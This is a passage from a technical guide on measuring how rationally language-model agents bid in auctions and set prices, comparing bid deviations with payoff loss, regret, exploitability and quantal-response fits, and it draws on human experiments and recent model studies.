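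The human data come from Kagel and Levin's *Independent Private Value Auctions* (1993). Their subjects, mostly business and economics students at the University of Houston, bid for real money in groups of five or ten, with values from $0 to $28.30. The table gives the results for groups of five.

| Bids | Compared with | Below | Equal | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 models, second-price | Value | 66% | 22% | 12% |
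| People, second-price | Value | 6% | 27% | 67% |
| People, first-price | Value | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| People, first-price | Equilibrium bid | 20% | 2% | 78% |

In the second-price auction, the models underbid, while people overbid. Kagel and Levin suggest that people overbid because a higher bid seems to improve the chance of winning at little cost, and experience rarely corrects this impression. With five bidders, the winner lost money only about a quarter of the time.

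The slope of the human bids was 1.02, not significantly different from the correct slope of 1, because people mostly added a fixed amount to their value. The slope alone would not have shown that they overbid, so an evaluator who reports a slope should also report the intercept.

The figures in the "equal" column are less comparable than they look, because Kagel and Levin counted a bid as equal if it was within five cents of the benchmark, while the GPT-4 models bid in whole dollars over a much wider range. Rules on which bids are allowed matter even more. Kagel and Levin note that earlier experiments had reported people converging on the dominant strategy, but those experiments did not allow bids above value.

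Shah and colleagues first attributed the models' overbids to repeated play, in which the prompt encouraged exploration. When they reran the auctions as single rounds, overbidding almost disappeared. But the 2026 revision also uses single rounds, and GPT-4o still bid more than 2% above its value about 13% of the time, so exploration does not fully explain the overbids.

The 2025 study also split the squared error into the parts from bids above and below value, under several versions of the prompt.

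| Addition to the second-price prompt | Squared error, above value | Squared error, below value | Total | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,213 | 78,652 | 85,865 | 0.48 |
| Describes the auction as a clock | 177 | 85,488 | 85,665 | 0.30 |
| Asks what a higher or lower bid would do | 1,160 | 24,591 | 25,751 | 0.84 |
| Advises bidding one's value | 2,665 | 5,521 | 8,186 | 0.95 |
| Advises bidding half one's value | 169 | 141,137 | 141,306 | −0.83 |

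With no addition, the total corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about $19.50 per bid, a fifth of the range of values. The clock description removed nearly all overbidding, which the study counts as an improvement, but underbidding grew by almost the same amount, so the total was nearly unchanged.

The $R^2$ values in the last column can also mislead. $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variation of the bids around their own average. The clock description did not change the squared error but made the bids less varied, so $R^2$ fell from 0.48 to 0.30. A negative value means the bids were further from the benchmark than from their own average. To show how far bids are from the benchmark, an evaluator should report the error itself.

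### Below value or below equilibrium

The last two rows of the table of human bids describe the same bids, of which 92% were below the bidder's value and 78% were above the equilibrium bid. Bidders in a first-price auction have to bid below their value to make a profit, so "underbidding" relative to value is not a mistake.

The 2025 study classifies bids in every auction format by comparing them with the bidder's value. Its first-price "underbids" therefore include all the equilibrium bids, which are below value. The models tended to bid more than the risk-neutral equilibrium. They also did so in further tests with four and five bidders, where the average bid at each value was mostly at or above the equilibrium bid. In the 2026 revision, among first-price bids that missed the equilibrium by more than 2%, 86% of GPT-4o's and 98% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were too high.

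Kendall's tau between bids and values was about 0.67 in every format of the 2025 study. Ignoring ties, about five in six pairs of bids were in the same order as the values. An agent that bids half its value in one round and nine tenths in the next will put some pairs in the wrong order even if it understands the auction. The agents had been prompted to vary their strategies, so a tau below 1 does not show that they were confused.

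In the third-price auction, the $99 cap on bids appears to have ruled out the equilibrium bid of twice the value for every value of 50 or more. An agent that bid twice its value when it could and 99 otherwise would still have a signed deviation of −25. The cap also changes the equilibrium, so twice the value is the wrong benchmark even for values below 50.

A safer test is whether the models bid below their value. Kagel and Levin point out that in a third-price auction, bidding one's value is always at least as good as bidding less, for the same reason as in a second-price auction. In the single-round rerun, the models never bid above their value and often bid well below it. The cap does not explain those low bids. Among human bidders, 90% of bids were above value in auctions with five bidders, where the equilibrium bid was a third more than value.

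### Missing bids in clock auctions

The 2025 study found that models played better when the price rose on a clock than when bids were sealed. The 2026 revision gives the error sizes. With correlated private values, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% of the average benchmark in sealed-bid auctions, 0.8% in clock auctions that announced each bidder's exit, and 0.5% in clock auctions that did not.

These averages cover different bidders. Sealed auctions record everyone's bid, while clock auctions record only the exits of the losers, who usually have lower values. In the three-bidder example, values average 50 overall but 37.5 among the losers. Agents that always bid or drop out at 90% of their value would therefore have an average absolute deviation of 5 in sealed auctions and 3.75 in clock auctions, despite using the same strategy.

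Shah and colleagues divide by the average benchmark of the bids they recorded. This removes the difference in this example, but it would not if the errors were a fixed number of dollars. A simpler remedy is to leave the winners out of the sealed-bid data too. GPT-4o's improvement is far too large for the missing winners to explain, but they might explain a small one.

Three of the clock results for other models are based on only two usable bids each. GPT-5 mini has none because it stated the dominant strategy instead of going through the price steps. Counting those missing bids as failures would penalise the model for giving a correct answer in the wrong format.

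### The winner's curse

In common-value auctions, the benchmark has to allow for the winner's curse, which means that the winner has probably overestimated the item's value. In the earlier example of three companies bidding for an oil lease, the highest estimate was too high by 10 on average. A company with an estimate of 60 should therefore expect the lease to be worth about 50 if it wins, assuming that the lease could have been worth almost anything beforehand.

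Bidding 50 in a first-price auction would only break even. To find the equilibrium, suppose every company bids its estimate minus some amount $k$, and one company considers raising its bid by a small amount $d$. It already wins a third of the time, and in those cases it would pay $d$ more. In return, it would win some additional auctions, with probability $d/40$, in which its estimate nearly ties with the highest rival estimate. When two estimates tie for highest, both are too high by $20/3$ on average, so each additional win earns $k-20/3$. In equilibrium the cost equals the gain:

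$$\frac{d}{3}=\frac{d}{40}\left(k-\frac{20}{3}\right),$$

which gives $k=20$. In a second-price auction, a small change in the bid matters only when estimates nearly tie, so the equilibrium bid is the estimate minus $20/3$.

| For an estimate of 60 | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Naive bid | 60 | 60 |
| Equilibrium bid | 40 | 53.3 |
| Winner's average profit if everyone is naive | −10 | 0 |
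| Winner's average profit in equilibrium | 10 | 6.7 |

For a bidder with an estimate of 60 in a first-price auction, a bid of 45 is above equilibrium but profitable on average if the rivals shade by the same amount, while a bid of 55 loses money. Distance from equilibrium does not show which bid loses money, so an evaluator looking for the winner's curse should also compare bids with the break-even bid of 50. The models in *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* shaded their high bids somewhat but still overpaid, as the bidder in this example would by bidding 55.

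All five models in the 2026 revision had larger errors in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as did people. GPT-4o's errors were 60% and 41%, compared with an estimated 48% and 18% for people. Shah and colleagues present this ordering as a human regularity that the models preserve, but the table shows that bidders who bid their estimate of the item's value in both formats would also produce it, because the first-price benchmark is further from that estimate.

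The item in that experiment was worth between 20 and 29, and the estimates could be off by up to 20. Any estimate from 9 to 40 leaves all the possible values equally likely, so bidders learn nothing about the item's worth from it. They receive such an estimate about 78% of the time, which makes a benchmark that rises steadily with the estimate unsuitable.

A simpler test of the same mistake needs no rival bidders. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a game in which a buyer bids for a company whose worth, $v$, only the seller knows. The company is worth $1.5v$ to the buyer, and the seller accepts any bid of at least $v$. Suppose $v$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A buyer who bids 60 loses money on average, because the seller accepts only if $v$ is 60 or less, and the company is then worth an average of only 45 to the buyer. The bid looks reasonable because the company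 is worth 75 to the buyer on average across all values of $v$. With any positive bid up to 100, the buyer loses an average of a quarter of the bid when the seller accepts, so the best bid is zero.

People overbid in this kind of game even without a strategic opponent, but they mostly stop when the choice is presented as explicit lotteries. Some of the winner's curse therefore comes from failing to consider what acceptance implies, rather than from misjudging other players. An evaluator could give a model both tasks to test for this failure.

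### Distances across formats and value ranges

A $2 error is more serious when values go up to $28 than when they go up to $99. Dividing the error by the average benchmark bid, as Shah and colleagues do, accounts for this but makes errors look larger in auction formats with lower benchmarks. With private values, GPT-4o's percentage error was about three times as large in the first-price auction (27.6%) as in the second-price auction (8.7%), but its dollar error was only about twice as large (roughly $4.50 compared with $2.10).

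The revision treats larger errors as a sign that a format is harder. However, an agent that ignored the payment rule and always bid 90% of its value would have an error of 35% in the first-price auction and 10% in the second-price auction. The first-price auction would seem harder for the agent, even though it used the same rule in both. To test whether an agent responds to the payment rule, an evaluator should give it the same values in both formats and compare the bids directly. When Shah and colleagues removed the planning and reflection steps in 2025, the models bid almost the same in both formats.

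This also limits what we can conclude from GPT-4o's similarity to people. Shah and colleagues rank five private-value formats by the size of the errors, once for people and once for GPT-4o. The two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs of formats, a Kendall's tau of 0.60. This agreement could help a researcher decide which formats to test on people, but it does not mean that GPT-4o and people make the same mistakes, since their errors in the second-price auction mostly go in opposite directions.

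The percentage error also depends on the number of bidders. In a first-price auction, someone who always bids their full value has an average error of 50% of the benchmark with three bidders but only 25% with five, because the benchmark is higher. The revision estimates the human error at 24.8% by fitting a statistical model to Kagel and Levin's published summaries. Bidding full value with five bidders would produce almost the same error, yet 92% of the human bids in five-bidder groups were below value. The estimate is probably too high unless a minority of the bids were extremely low. Claude 3.5 Haiku's similar error of 24.1% is therefore weak evidence that it bids like a person.

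Two agents can also be equally far from the benchmark in the same auction format and earn different amounts. In the three-bidder first-price auction, an agent that always bids its full value has an average absolute deviation of 16.7, and so does an agent that bids 33.3 whatever its value. The first agent never earns anything. Against two rivals who play the equilibrium strategy, the second earns an average of 4.2 per round, half of what it would earn by playing that strategy too.

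## Measuring what a deviation costs: payoff loss, regret and exploitability

To find out how much a mistake matters, an evaluator has to measure it in profit rather than in bids, because a bid can be far from the benchmark and still earn almost as much as the best bid. Economists debated this in the 1980s, when experiments seemed to reject simple equilibrium models of first-price auctions because people's bids differed from the predicted ones. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that it is more natural to judge bidders by their expected payoffs, and that on this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the models.

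### Why large bid errors can cost little

Suppose that two of three bidders in a first-price auction play the equilibrium, and the third bids $k$ times the equilibrium bid, or $\tfrac23kv$. As long as this bid stays below 66.7, the rivals' maximum, it beats any rival whose value is below $kv$. It therefore wins with probability $(kv/100)^2$ and earns on average

$$\left(v-\tfrac23kv\right)\left(\frac{kv}{100}\right)^2=\frac{v^3}{30{,}000}\,k^2(3-2k).$$

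The factor $k^2(3-2k)$ equals 1 when $k=1$, so it is the share of the best payoff that the bidder keeps. If the bid is off by a fraction $e$, so that $k=1+e$, the share lost is $3e^2+2e^3$. Halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The table shows the results for a value of 60.

| Bid | Compared with equilibrium | Expected payoff | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% too low | 6.1 | 16% |
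| 35 | 12.5% too low | 6.9 | 4% |
| 40 | Equal | 7.2 | 0% |
| 45 | 12.5% too high | 6.8 | 5% |
| 50 | 25% too high | 5.6 | 22% |
| 60 | 50% too high | 0 | 100% |

The same formula works in a second-price auction where the rivals bid their values. A bidder who values the item at 60 but bids 50 has $k=5/6$ and loses 7.4% of the best payoff. The highest rival bid falls between 50 and 60 in 11% of auctions. In those auctions the bidder misses an average profit of about 4.8, so the expected loss over all auctions is 0.53.

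The formulas match because of revenue equivalence. A bidder who bids $k$ times the benchmark makes the same bid as an equilibrium bidder with value $kv$, whose expected payment is the same in both formats.

The cost of a deviation also depends heavily on the bidder's value. The best bid earns 24.3 on average at a value of 90 but only 0.27 at a value of 20, so a bidder with a value of 20 can never lose more than 0.27 on average by bidding too low. Values below 50 make up half of all draws but contribute only a sixteenth of a bidder's expected profit.

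### The replies to Harrison

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) defended the experiments, many of which were their own, in a comment with the same title as Harrison's paper, *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*. They pointed out that Harrison reported only the median loss. A typical bid has little chance of winning, so a typical error costs the bidder little. They quoted the economist Daniel Friedman, who noted that by this reasoning the misbehaviour would look negligible even if four or more subjects all bid at random between zero and their value.

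In the three-bidder auction, a bidder that bids a random amount between zero and its value against equilibrium rivals loses an average of 1.8 when its value is the median, 50, and 11.4 when its value is 90. Averaged over all values, it loses 3.8 of the 8.3 it could have earned. Evaluators should therefore report the average or total loss rather than the median, which understates the large losses at high values.

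Cox and colleagues also found that subjects in one series of experiments earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, compared with $48.42 under risk-neutral equilibrium bidding. If the higher figure assumes that all the subjects change their bids together, as it appears to, the gap overstates the cost of each subject's own mistake. Suppose all three bidders in the running example bid 25% too high. Each then earns 4.2, half of the equilibrium profit of 8.3. If one bidder corrected its bids while its rivals kept overbidding, it would earn 5.3. Its own mistake therefore costs it 1.2, and its rivals' overbidding accounts for the rest of the shortfall.

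The same researchers had also tested whether low stakes explain the high bids. If people bid carelessly because mistakes cost them little money, larger payoffs should bring their bids closer to the risk-neutral equilibrium. Tripling payoffs had no significant effect. Multiplying them by up to 20 moved bids slightly further above the equilibrium, but again not significantly. Flat payoffs therefore do not seem to explain why people overbid. An evaluator could run a similar test on a language model, but the test would change only the numbers in the prompt, since the model receives no money.

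They also object that Harrison's calculations compare amounts of expected utility, which economic theory defines only up to an arbitrary scale, so a difference in utility cannot be called small. An evaluator can avoid this problem by telling the agent to maximise average profit and measuring its losses in the same currency.

Kagel and Roth, in another comment from 1992, found that people's proportional errors were smaller when their values were higher and errors cost them more money. Cox and colleagues attributed part of this pattern to subjects who did not take the auction seriously when their values were low. Plotting a model's errors against its values would show whether it also makes most of its mistakes where they reduce its payoff only slightly.

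A mistake that loses the bidder little can still affect other people. If all three bidders bid 12.5% too high, each loses only 5% of the best available payoff, but the seller's expected revenue rises from 50 to 56.25. Such a mistake may also reveal a misunderstanding that would lose the bidder much more in another auction. Evaluators should therefore report distance and payoff loss together.

### Calculating payoff loss

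Payoff loss is the expected payoff of the best available bid minus that of the bid the agent made:

$$L(b)=\max_{b'}U(b',v)-U(b,v).$$

Here $U(b,v)$ is the average profit from bidding $b$ with value $v$ when the rivals keep to their strategies. In a first-price auction, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the rivals' strategies, either by scripting them or by estimating them from their recorded bids.
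2. For each permitted bid, multiply the probability of winning by the profit from winning.
3. Subtract the result for the agent's bid from the highest result.
4. Average these losses over all the agent's rounds.

Applied to the three agents from the previous section, whose values were 30, 45, 60 and 90, this gives a different picture from distance.

| | Absolute deviation | Root-mean-square deviation | Average payoff loss | Share of best payoff lost |
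|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, always 10 off | 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Agent B, always 2 too high | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Agent C, one bid 20 too high | 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 40% |

Agent C has half of Agent A's absolute deviation but loses twice as much, because its only mistake came at a value of 90.

In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is optimal whatever the rivals bid, but the loss from bidding something else depends on their bids. For example, if values are at most 100 and both rivals bid half their values, neither bids above 50, so a bidder with a value of 60 can bid 50 instead of 60 without lowering its expected payoff.

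With only recorded bids to work from, an evaluator can score each of the agent's bids against the rivals' bids from every round, not just the round in which the agent made it. This gives a less noisy estimate, but the estimate is valid only if the bidders' values are independent and the rivals do not react to the agent.

### Regret with hindsight

The main measures differ in what they hold fixed. Payoff loss is the difference between average payoffs, taken over everything the rivals might do, while regret is calculated from what they actually did.

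| Measure | What stays fixed | What the agent could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff loss | Rivals' strategies | Any other bid |
| Round-by-round regret | Rivals' actual bids | The best bid in each round separately |
| External regret | Rivals' actual bids | One bid or rule for the whole series |
| Policy regret | How rivals react to the agent | One bid or rule for the whole series |
| Exploitability | All other players' strategies, for each player in turn | Any other strategy |

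If $a_t$ is the agent's move in round $t$, $r_t$ is the rivals' move and $\pi$ is the agent's profit, external regret is

$$\max_a\sum_t\pi(a,r_t)-\sum_t\pi(a_t,r_t).$$

Suppose an agent values the item at 60 in each of four rounds of a first-price auction and bids 40 each time. The last column of the table shows the profit from bidding one dollar more than the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Profit from 40 | Profit from 36 | Best profit in hindsight |
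|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20 | 24 | 37 |
| 35 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 58 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 48 | 74 |

In hindsight, the best fixed bid is 36, so external regret is 8, and round-by-round regret is 34. If the rivals play the equilibrium, however, the best bid is 40, which earns 7.2 on average, compared with 7.0 for a bid of 36. Both kinds of regret make a rational bidder look mistaken here, but for different reasons.

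Round-by-round regret compares the agent with someone who already knows the other bids. With a value of 60, such a bidder would win just above the highest rival bid whenever that bid was below 60. Against equilibrium rivals, it would earn on average

$$\int_0^{60}(60-m)\,\frac{2m}{66.7^2}\,dm=16.2,$$

where $m$ is the highest rival bid. The equilibrium bidder expects 7.2, so it has an average regret of 9.0 per round, and more data will not reduce this figure.

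Researchers sometimes split this regret into the amount overpaid on wins and the profit missed on losses.

| Bid with value 60 | Average profit | Overpaid on wins | Missed on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 1.2 |

The split shows whether an agent bids above or below the best bid. But every row adds up to 16.2, and no bid can bring both kinds of regret to zero, so it is more useful to compare an agent's regret with the best bidder's, which is 9.0.

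### Why a few rounds exaggerate regret

External regret is a fairer measure because the alternative cannot change from round to round. Over a long series against equilibrium rivals, the best fixed bid at a value of 60 settles near 40, and the equilibrium bidder's regret per round falls towards zero. In a short series, however, the evaluator picks the alternative that happened to suit those rounds. After one round, external regret equals round-by-round regret, which averages 9.0. After two rounds, the best fixed bid in hindsight would have earned an average of 13.9 per round, so the equilibrium bidder still appears to lose 6.7 per round when its true loss is zero.

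The bias grows with the number of alternatives. In most auction experiments the agent's value changes every round, so the alternative has to be a rule, such as bidding a fixed share of one's value. If the evaluator instead allows a separate bid for every possible value, and each value comes up only once in a session, external regret equals round-by-round regret.

Scripted rivals remove the problem, because the evaluator can calculate the expected profit of every bid exactly and report payoff loss. If the rivals' strategies are unknown, the evaluator can choose the best alternative from half of the rounds and score it on the other half. In the four-round example, the apparent gain from bidding 36 would then disappear on average. This estimate can be slightly lower than the true regret, because the alternative chosen from the first half may not be the best one, but luck in the first half does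 not inflate it.

Running a scripted equilibrium bidder for the same number of rounds against the same rivals also helps. Its regret shows how much of a model's regret the method would measure even for a player that made no mistakes. These steps correct the bias, but reducing the random noise in profits takes more rounds and sessions.

### Rivals who react

External regret treats the rivals' moves as a fixed recording. This makes sense when opponents change every round, but it can go badly wrong when the same opponents meet repeatedly. Policy regret allows the rivals to respond to the alternative. If $r_t$ now depends on the agent's earlier moves, it is

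$$\max_a\sum_t\pi\big(a,r_t(a,\dots,a)\big)-\sum_t\pi\big(a_t,r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big).$$

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, played against tit-for-tat, shows how far the two measures can differ. The alternatives are to cooperate in every round or to defect in every round.

| Agent's play | Points earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 20 | 0 |
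| Always defects | 14 | 0 | 16 |

The cooperative agent's opponent cooperated in all ten rounds. If those moves are held fixed, defecting every round would have earned the agent 50 points, so its external regret is 20. In the real game, however, the opponent would have started defecting after the first round. The agent that always defected has no external regret because defecting was the best reply to each of its opponent's moves, even though its own defections had provoked the opponent to defect in nine of the ten rounds.

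Measuring policy regret requires rerunning the whole series with the alternative in place. This is easy with scripted rivals, but language-model rivals require new model calls for each alternative, and their memories must start from the same point each time.

### Exploitability

Exploitability applies payoff loss to everyone in the game. NashConv, a common version, adds up what each player $i$ could gain by switching to a best reply while the others keep their strategies $\sigma_{-i}$:

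$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma)=\sum_i\left[\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\right].$$

Exploitability is zero only in equilibrium. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of players, so the same three bidders can have an exploitability of 4.7 in one paper and 1.6 in another. The table applies the formula to a first-price auction in which all three bidders follow the same rule.

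| Everyone bids | Each earns | A best reply would earn | Gain per player | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of value | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Two thirds of value | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Five sixths of value | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Full value | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 11.1 |

In the first row, two rivals each bid half their value, so neither bids above 50. The bidder's best reply is to bid two thirds of its own value, up to a maximum of 50, which earns an average profit of 14.1 over all values.

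In a small auction, a computer can find the exact best reply by trying every bid. In a small card game, it can work backwards from the end, given the probability of each move the opponent could make in every situation. If the opponent is a language model, researchers can estimate these probabilities by prompting it many times in each situation, including those that rarely arise.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses exact best replies to measure the exploitability, averaged over players, of game-playing programs that language models helped write. The tests cover Liar's Dice and two simplified forms of poker. Adding a component that guessed hidden information partly from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Such guesses could help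 against ordinary opponents, but a best-replying opponent can exploit them by acting deceptively.

Larger games have too many situations for an exact calculation, but researchers can freeze the agent and train another program to beat it. This exploiter's gain is a lower bound on what a best reply would gain, since a better exploiter might gain more. Suppose an exploiter faces two bidders who bid half their values, but it can bid only a fixed share of its own value. Its best share is about 56%, which gains 0.7, less than half of the 1.6 that an unrestricted best reply gains. A failure to exploit an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent plays well, unless the same exploiter has beaten other agents with known weaknesses.

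### Regret in a pricing game

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to a repeated pricing game. Two firms sell an identical product that costs 0.10 to make. Each chooses from 21 prices between 0.10 and 0.36, and the firm with the lower price sells 1,000 units. If the prices are equal, the firms split the sales.

When both firms charge $k$ steps above cost, each earns $6.5k$. A firm that undercuts by one step earns $13(k-1)$, which is more when $k > 2$. The one-round equilibria in which both firms charge the same price are therefore at the three lowest prices, where each firm earns at most 13.

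The researchers first had seven conventional learning algorithms play each other in all 28 pairings, for ten million rounds each. In 25 pairings, prices ended at equilibrium levels and NashConv was below 13, or 5% of the 260 that a monopolist could earn. In one of the exceptions, two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried, kept prices near the maximum, and NashConv was 217.

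Google's Gemini 3 Flash then played four of the algorithms, with ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each. Every 25 rounds it received a summary of its own sales and profits and chose a probability for each price. It earned 71 to 72% of the two firms' combined profit, mostly by undercutting. Over the last 200 rounds, its external regret per round averaged about 20 less than its opponents'.

This is good evidence that the model adapted faster than these algorithms, but the regret gap is hard to interpret on its own. Each side's regret depends on the other's prices, so the two faced different problems. The algorithms were also still experimenting, as pairs of such algorithms typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. In a different set-up, both sides saw each other's past prices, and the algorithm could calculate what every price would have earned. In a single 300-round test, that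 algorithm took 71% of the profit against the same model.

Bichler and colleagues caution that their measure is not policy regret, and the difference matters most when prices are high. When two copies of Gemini set prices every round and could see each other's past prices, they kept prices well above the equilibrium. If both firms charge the maximum of 0.36, each earns 130, ten times the most it could earn in the one-round equilibria above. Undercutting once would earn a firm 247, a gain of 117, so NashConv for the two firms is 234. The prices are therefore not a one-round equilibrium, but keeping them high may not be a mistake, because undercutting might start a price war. To find out, an evaluator would have to make one firm undercut and let the other respond.

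### Regret in a market with hidden preferences

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses round-by-round regret in a harder game called Bazaar. A language model and three scripted sellers compete for 24 customers over about 80 rounds. Each seller offers every customer a product with three adjustable features and a price, and the customer picks the offer with the greatest value minus price. The model has to infer customers' preferences from the winning offers. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers change their preferences without warning.

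The evaluators know every customer's preferences, so they can calculate the highest profit available against the scripted sellers' actual offers. They divide the shortfall from that maximum into lost sales and sales made at too low a price. The table shows averages per run, mostly over ten runs, for some of the eleven models tested. Newer releases have since replaced all eleven. The two learning algorithms at the bottom are baselines.

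| Agent | Profit (dollars) | Lost sales (dollars) | Priced too low (dollars) | Share of hindsight profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | 2,976 | 2,678 | 3,628 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,614 | 1,565 | 4,264 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 1,936 | 1,570 | 5,058 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 266 | 7,703 | 3,054 | 2% |
| Thompson Sampling | 1,426 | – | – | – |
| EXP4 | 1,023 | – | – | – |

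With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost far fewer sales but gave away more profit on the sales it made. A single regret score would not show this change.

The shares in the last column are less informative about how much the models could improve, because nobody could capture all the profit available in hindsight without knowing the rivals' offers in advance. In the three-bidder auction, a perfectly rational bidder with a value of 60 captures only 44%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that even the best model in Bazaar has substantial room for improvement because it captures less than a third, but they do not estimate the achievable share. It is probably higher than 44%, since the scripted sellers change their prices gradually.

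The learning algorithms give a more realistic comparison. Thompson Sampling, which chooses offers according to their current probability of being the best, earned more than the basic versions of six of the eleven models. It did so with less information, because it learned only whether each offer had won, while the models also saw the winning product and price.

The rivals' reactions also complicate the ranking. When the model wins often, the scripted sellers cut their prices, which lowers the profit available to it later. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned less than the basic version of Opus 4.6 but captured a larger share of the available profit, 31.0% against 29.5%. The researchers also recalculated the available profit, replacing the rivals' actual offers in each round with the median across all the models' games. Opus 4.6 then led by 29.3% to 27.6%. The order of the two leaders therefore depends on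 whether the available profit is reduced to account for the price cuts a model provokes.

### Low regret without equilibrium play

An agent with almost no regret may still not be playing the equilibrium strategy. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows this with two learning agents in a repeated second-price auction. One agent values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Both use multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts towards the bids that would have earned the most so far.

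The average price was about 0.27, although it would have been 0.5 if both agents had played the dominant strategy of bidding their value. The stronger agent soon learned to bid above 0.5. All such bids win at the same price, so it had no incentive to bid exactly 1. From then on the weaker agent lost every round whatever it bid, so it had no incentive to raise its bids to 0.5. Its bids, which set the price, stayed spread between 0 and 0.5. Neither agent could have gained from a different fixed bid, so both had almost no regret.

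Low regret in a second-price auction therefore does not prove that a model bids its value. A bidder that always loses to bids well above its value has no regret, even if it bids at random. Evaluators can detect such bidding by using scripted rivals whose bids cover the whole range.

Low external regret for every player leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two bidders in a first-price auction both have a value of 1. They always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often, and a coin toss decides the winner. Each earns 0.271 on average. A fixed bid just above 0 would win a quarter of the rounds and earn 0.25. Fixed bids just above 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 would win more often but earn only 0.27. So neither bidder has any external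 regret, yet the seller receives an average of 0.46, compared with about 1 in the ordinary equilibrium, where the bidders compete the price up.

Whenever both bid 0.46, either could raise its expected profit from 0.27 to 0.53 by bidding 0.47. External regret misses this opportunity because it considers only one bid for all rounds. Swap regret looks for the best replacement for each of the agent's bids separately:

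$$\sum_x\max_y\sum_{t:\,a_t=x}\big[\pi(y,r_t)-\pi(x,r_t)\big].$$

In this first-price auction, if both bidders have almost no swap regret, the price does approach 1. But estimating swap regret takes much more data, because the evaluator chooses a separate replacement for every bid and each choice adds to the upward bias.

Such patterns may be rare in practice. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when two algorithms from a broad class that includes multiplicative weights settle into stable play in a first-price auction, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays roughly the other bidder's value. There is no such proof for language models. Low regret guarantees a minimum level of welfare in some auctions, but an evaluator has to look at a model's bids to find out whether it plays the equilibrium.

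## Fitting models of imperfect play and testing whether choices are consistent

Payoff loss measures how much an agent's mistakes reduce its payoff, but it does not explain them. Some researchers therefore fit a model of imperfect play to the agent's moves and report the fitted parameter as a measure of rationality. In quantal response models, mistakes come from noise, while in level-k models they come from reasoning too few steps ahead. Revealed preference tests do not require a theory of mistakes, because they only check whether a single goal could explain all of an agent's choices.

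### Quantal response

In a quantal response model, an agent may make any move, but it makes moves with higher expected payoffs more often. The usual version is the logit formula. If move $a$ earns $U(a)$ on average, its probability is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda U(a')}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly payoffs affect choices. At $\lambda=0$ every move is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the best move becomes almost certain.

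Suppose the agent has a value of 60 in the three-bidder first-price auction and can bid only 30, 40, 50 or 60. Against equilibrium rivals, these bids earn 6.1, 7.2, 5.6 and 0 on average. In 20 rounds with this value, the agent bids 30 four times, 40 thirteen times and 50 three times.

| | Bid 30 | Bid 40 | Bid 50 | Bid 60 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's bids | 20% | 65% | 15% | 0% | |
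| Formula, $\lambda=0$ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −27.7 |
| Formula, $\lambda=0.5$ | 28% | 49% | 22% | 1% | −19.0 |
| Formula, $\lambda=1$ | 21% | 65% | 14% | under 0.1% | −17.8 |
| Formula, $\lambda=3$ | 3% | 96% | 1% | under 0.1% | −28.5 |

The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that the formula gave to the agent's 20 bids, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. A program searches for the $\lambda$ with the highest log-likelihood. Here, that $\lambda$ is about 0.98.

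At this best-fitting $\lambda$, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, which implies that the average payoff under the formula equals the agent's own average payoff. So if the rivals' behaviour is fixed, $\lambda$ is payoff loss on a different scale. Two agents that face the same choices and lose the same amount get the same $\lambda$, even if their bids differ.

For example, an agent that bids 50 every time earns 5.6 on average, and its fitted $\lambda$ is about 0.15. With that $\lambda$, the formula predicts a bid of 50 only 27% of the time. The agent is completely predictable and may be averse to risk, but under the formula its behaviour is mostly noise.

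Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey turned this idea into an equilibrium in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes these errors and correctly expects the others to do the same. The rivals' errors change the payoff of each bid, which changes the bidder's own probabilities. For every candidate $\lambda$, a program therefore has to recalculate the probabilities until they stop changing. Some evaluations instead use an estimate of how the opponents behave.

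### Payoff units and temperature

If the researcher recorded profits in cents instead of dollars, every $U$ would be 100 times larger and the fitted $\lambda$ would fall from 0.98 to 0.0098, even though the bids were the same. So values of $\lambda$ from games with different payoffs are not comparable.

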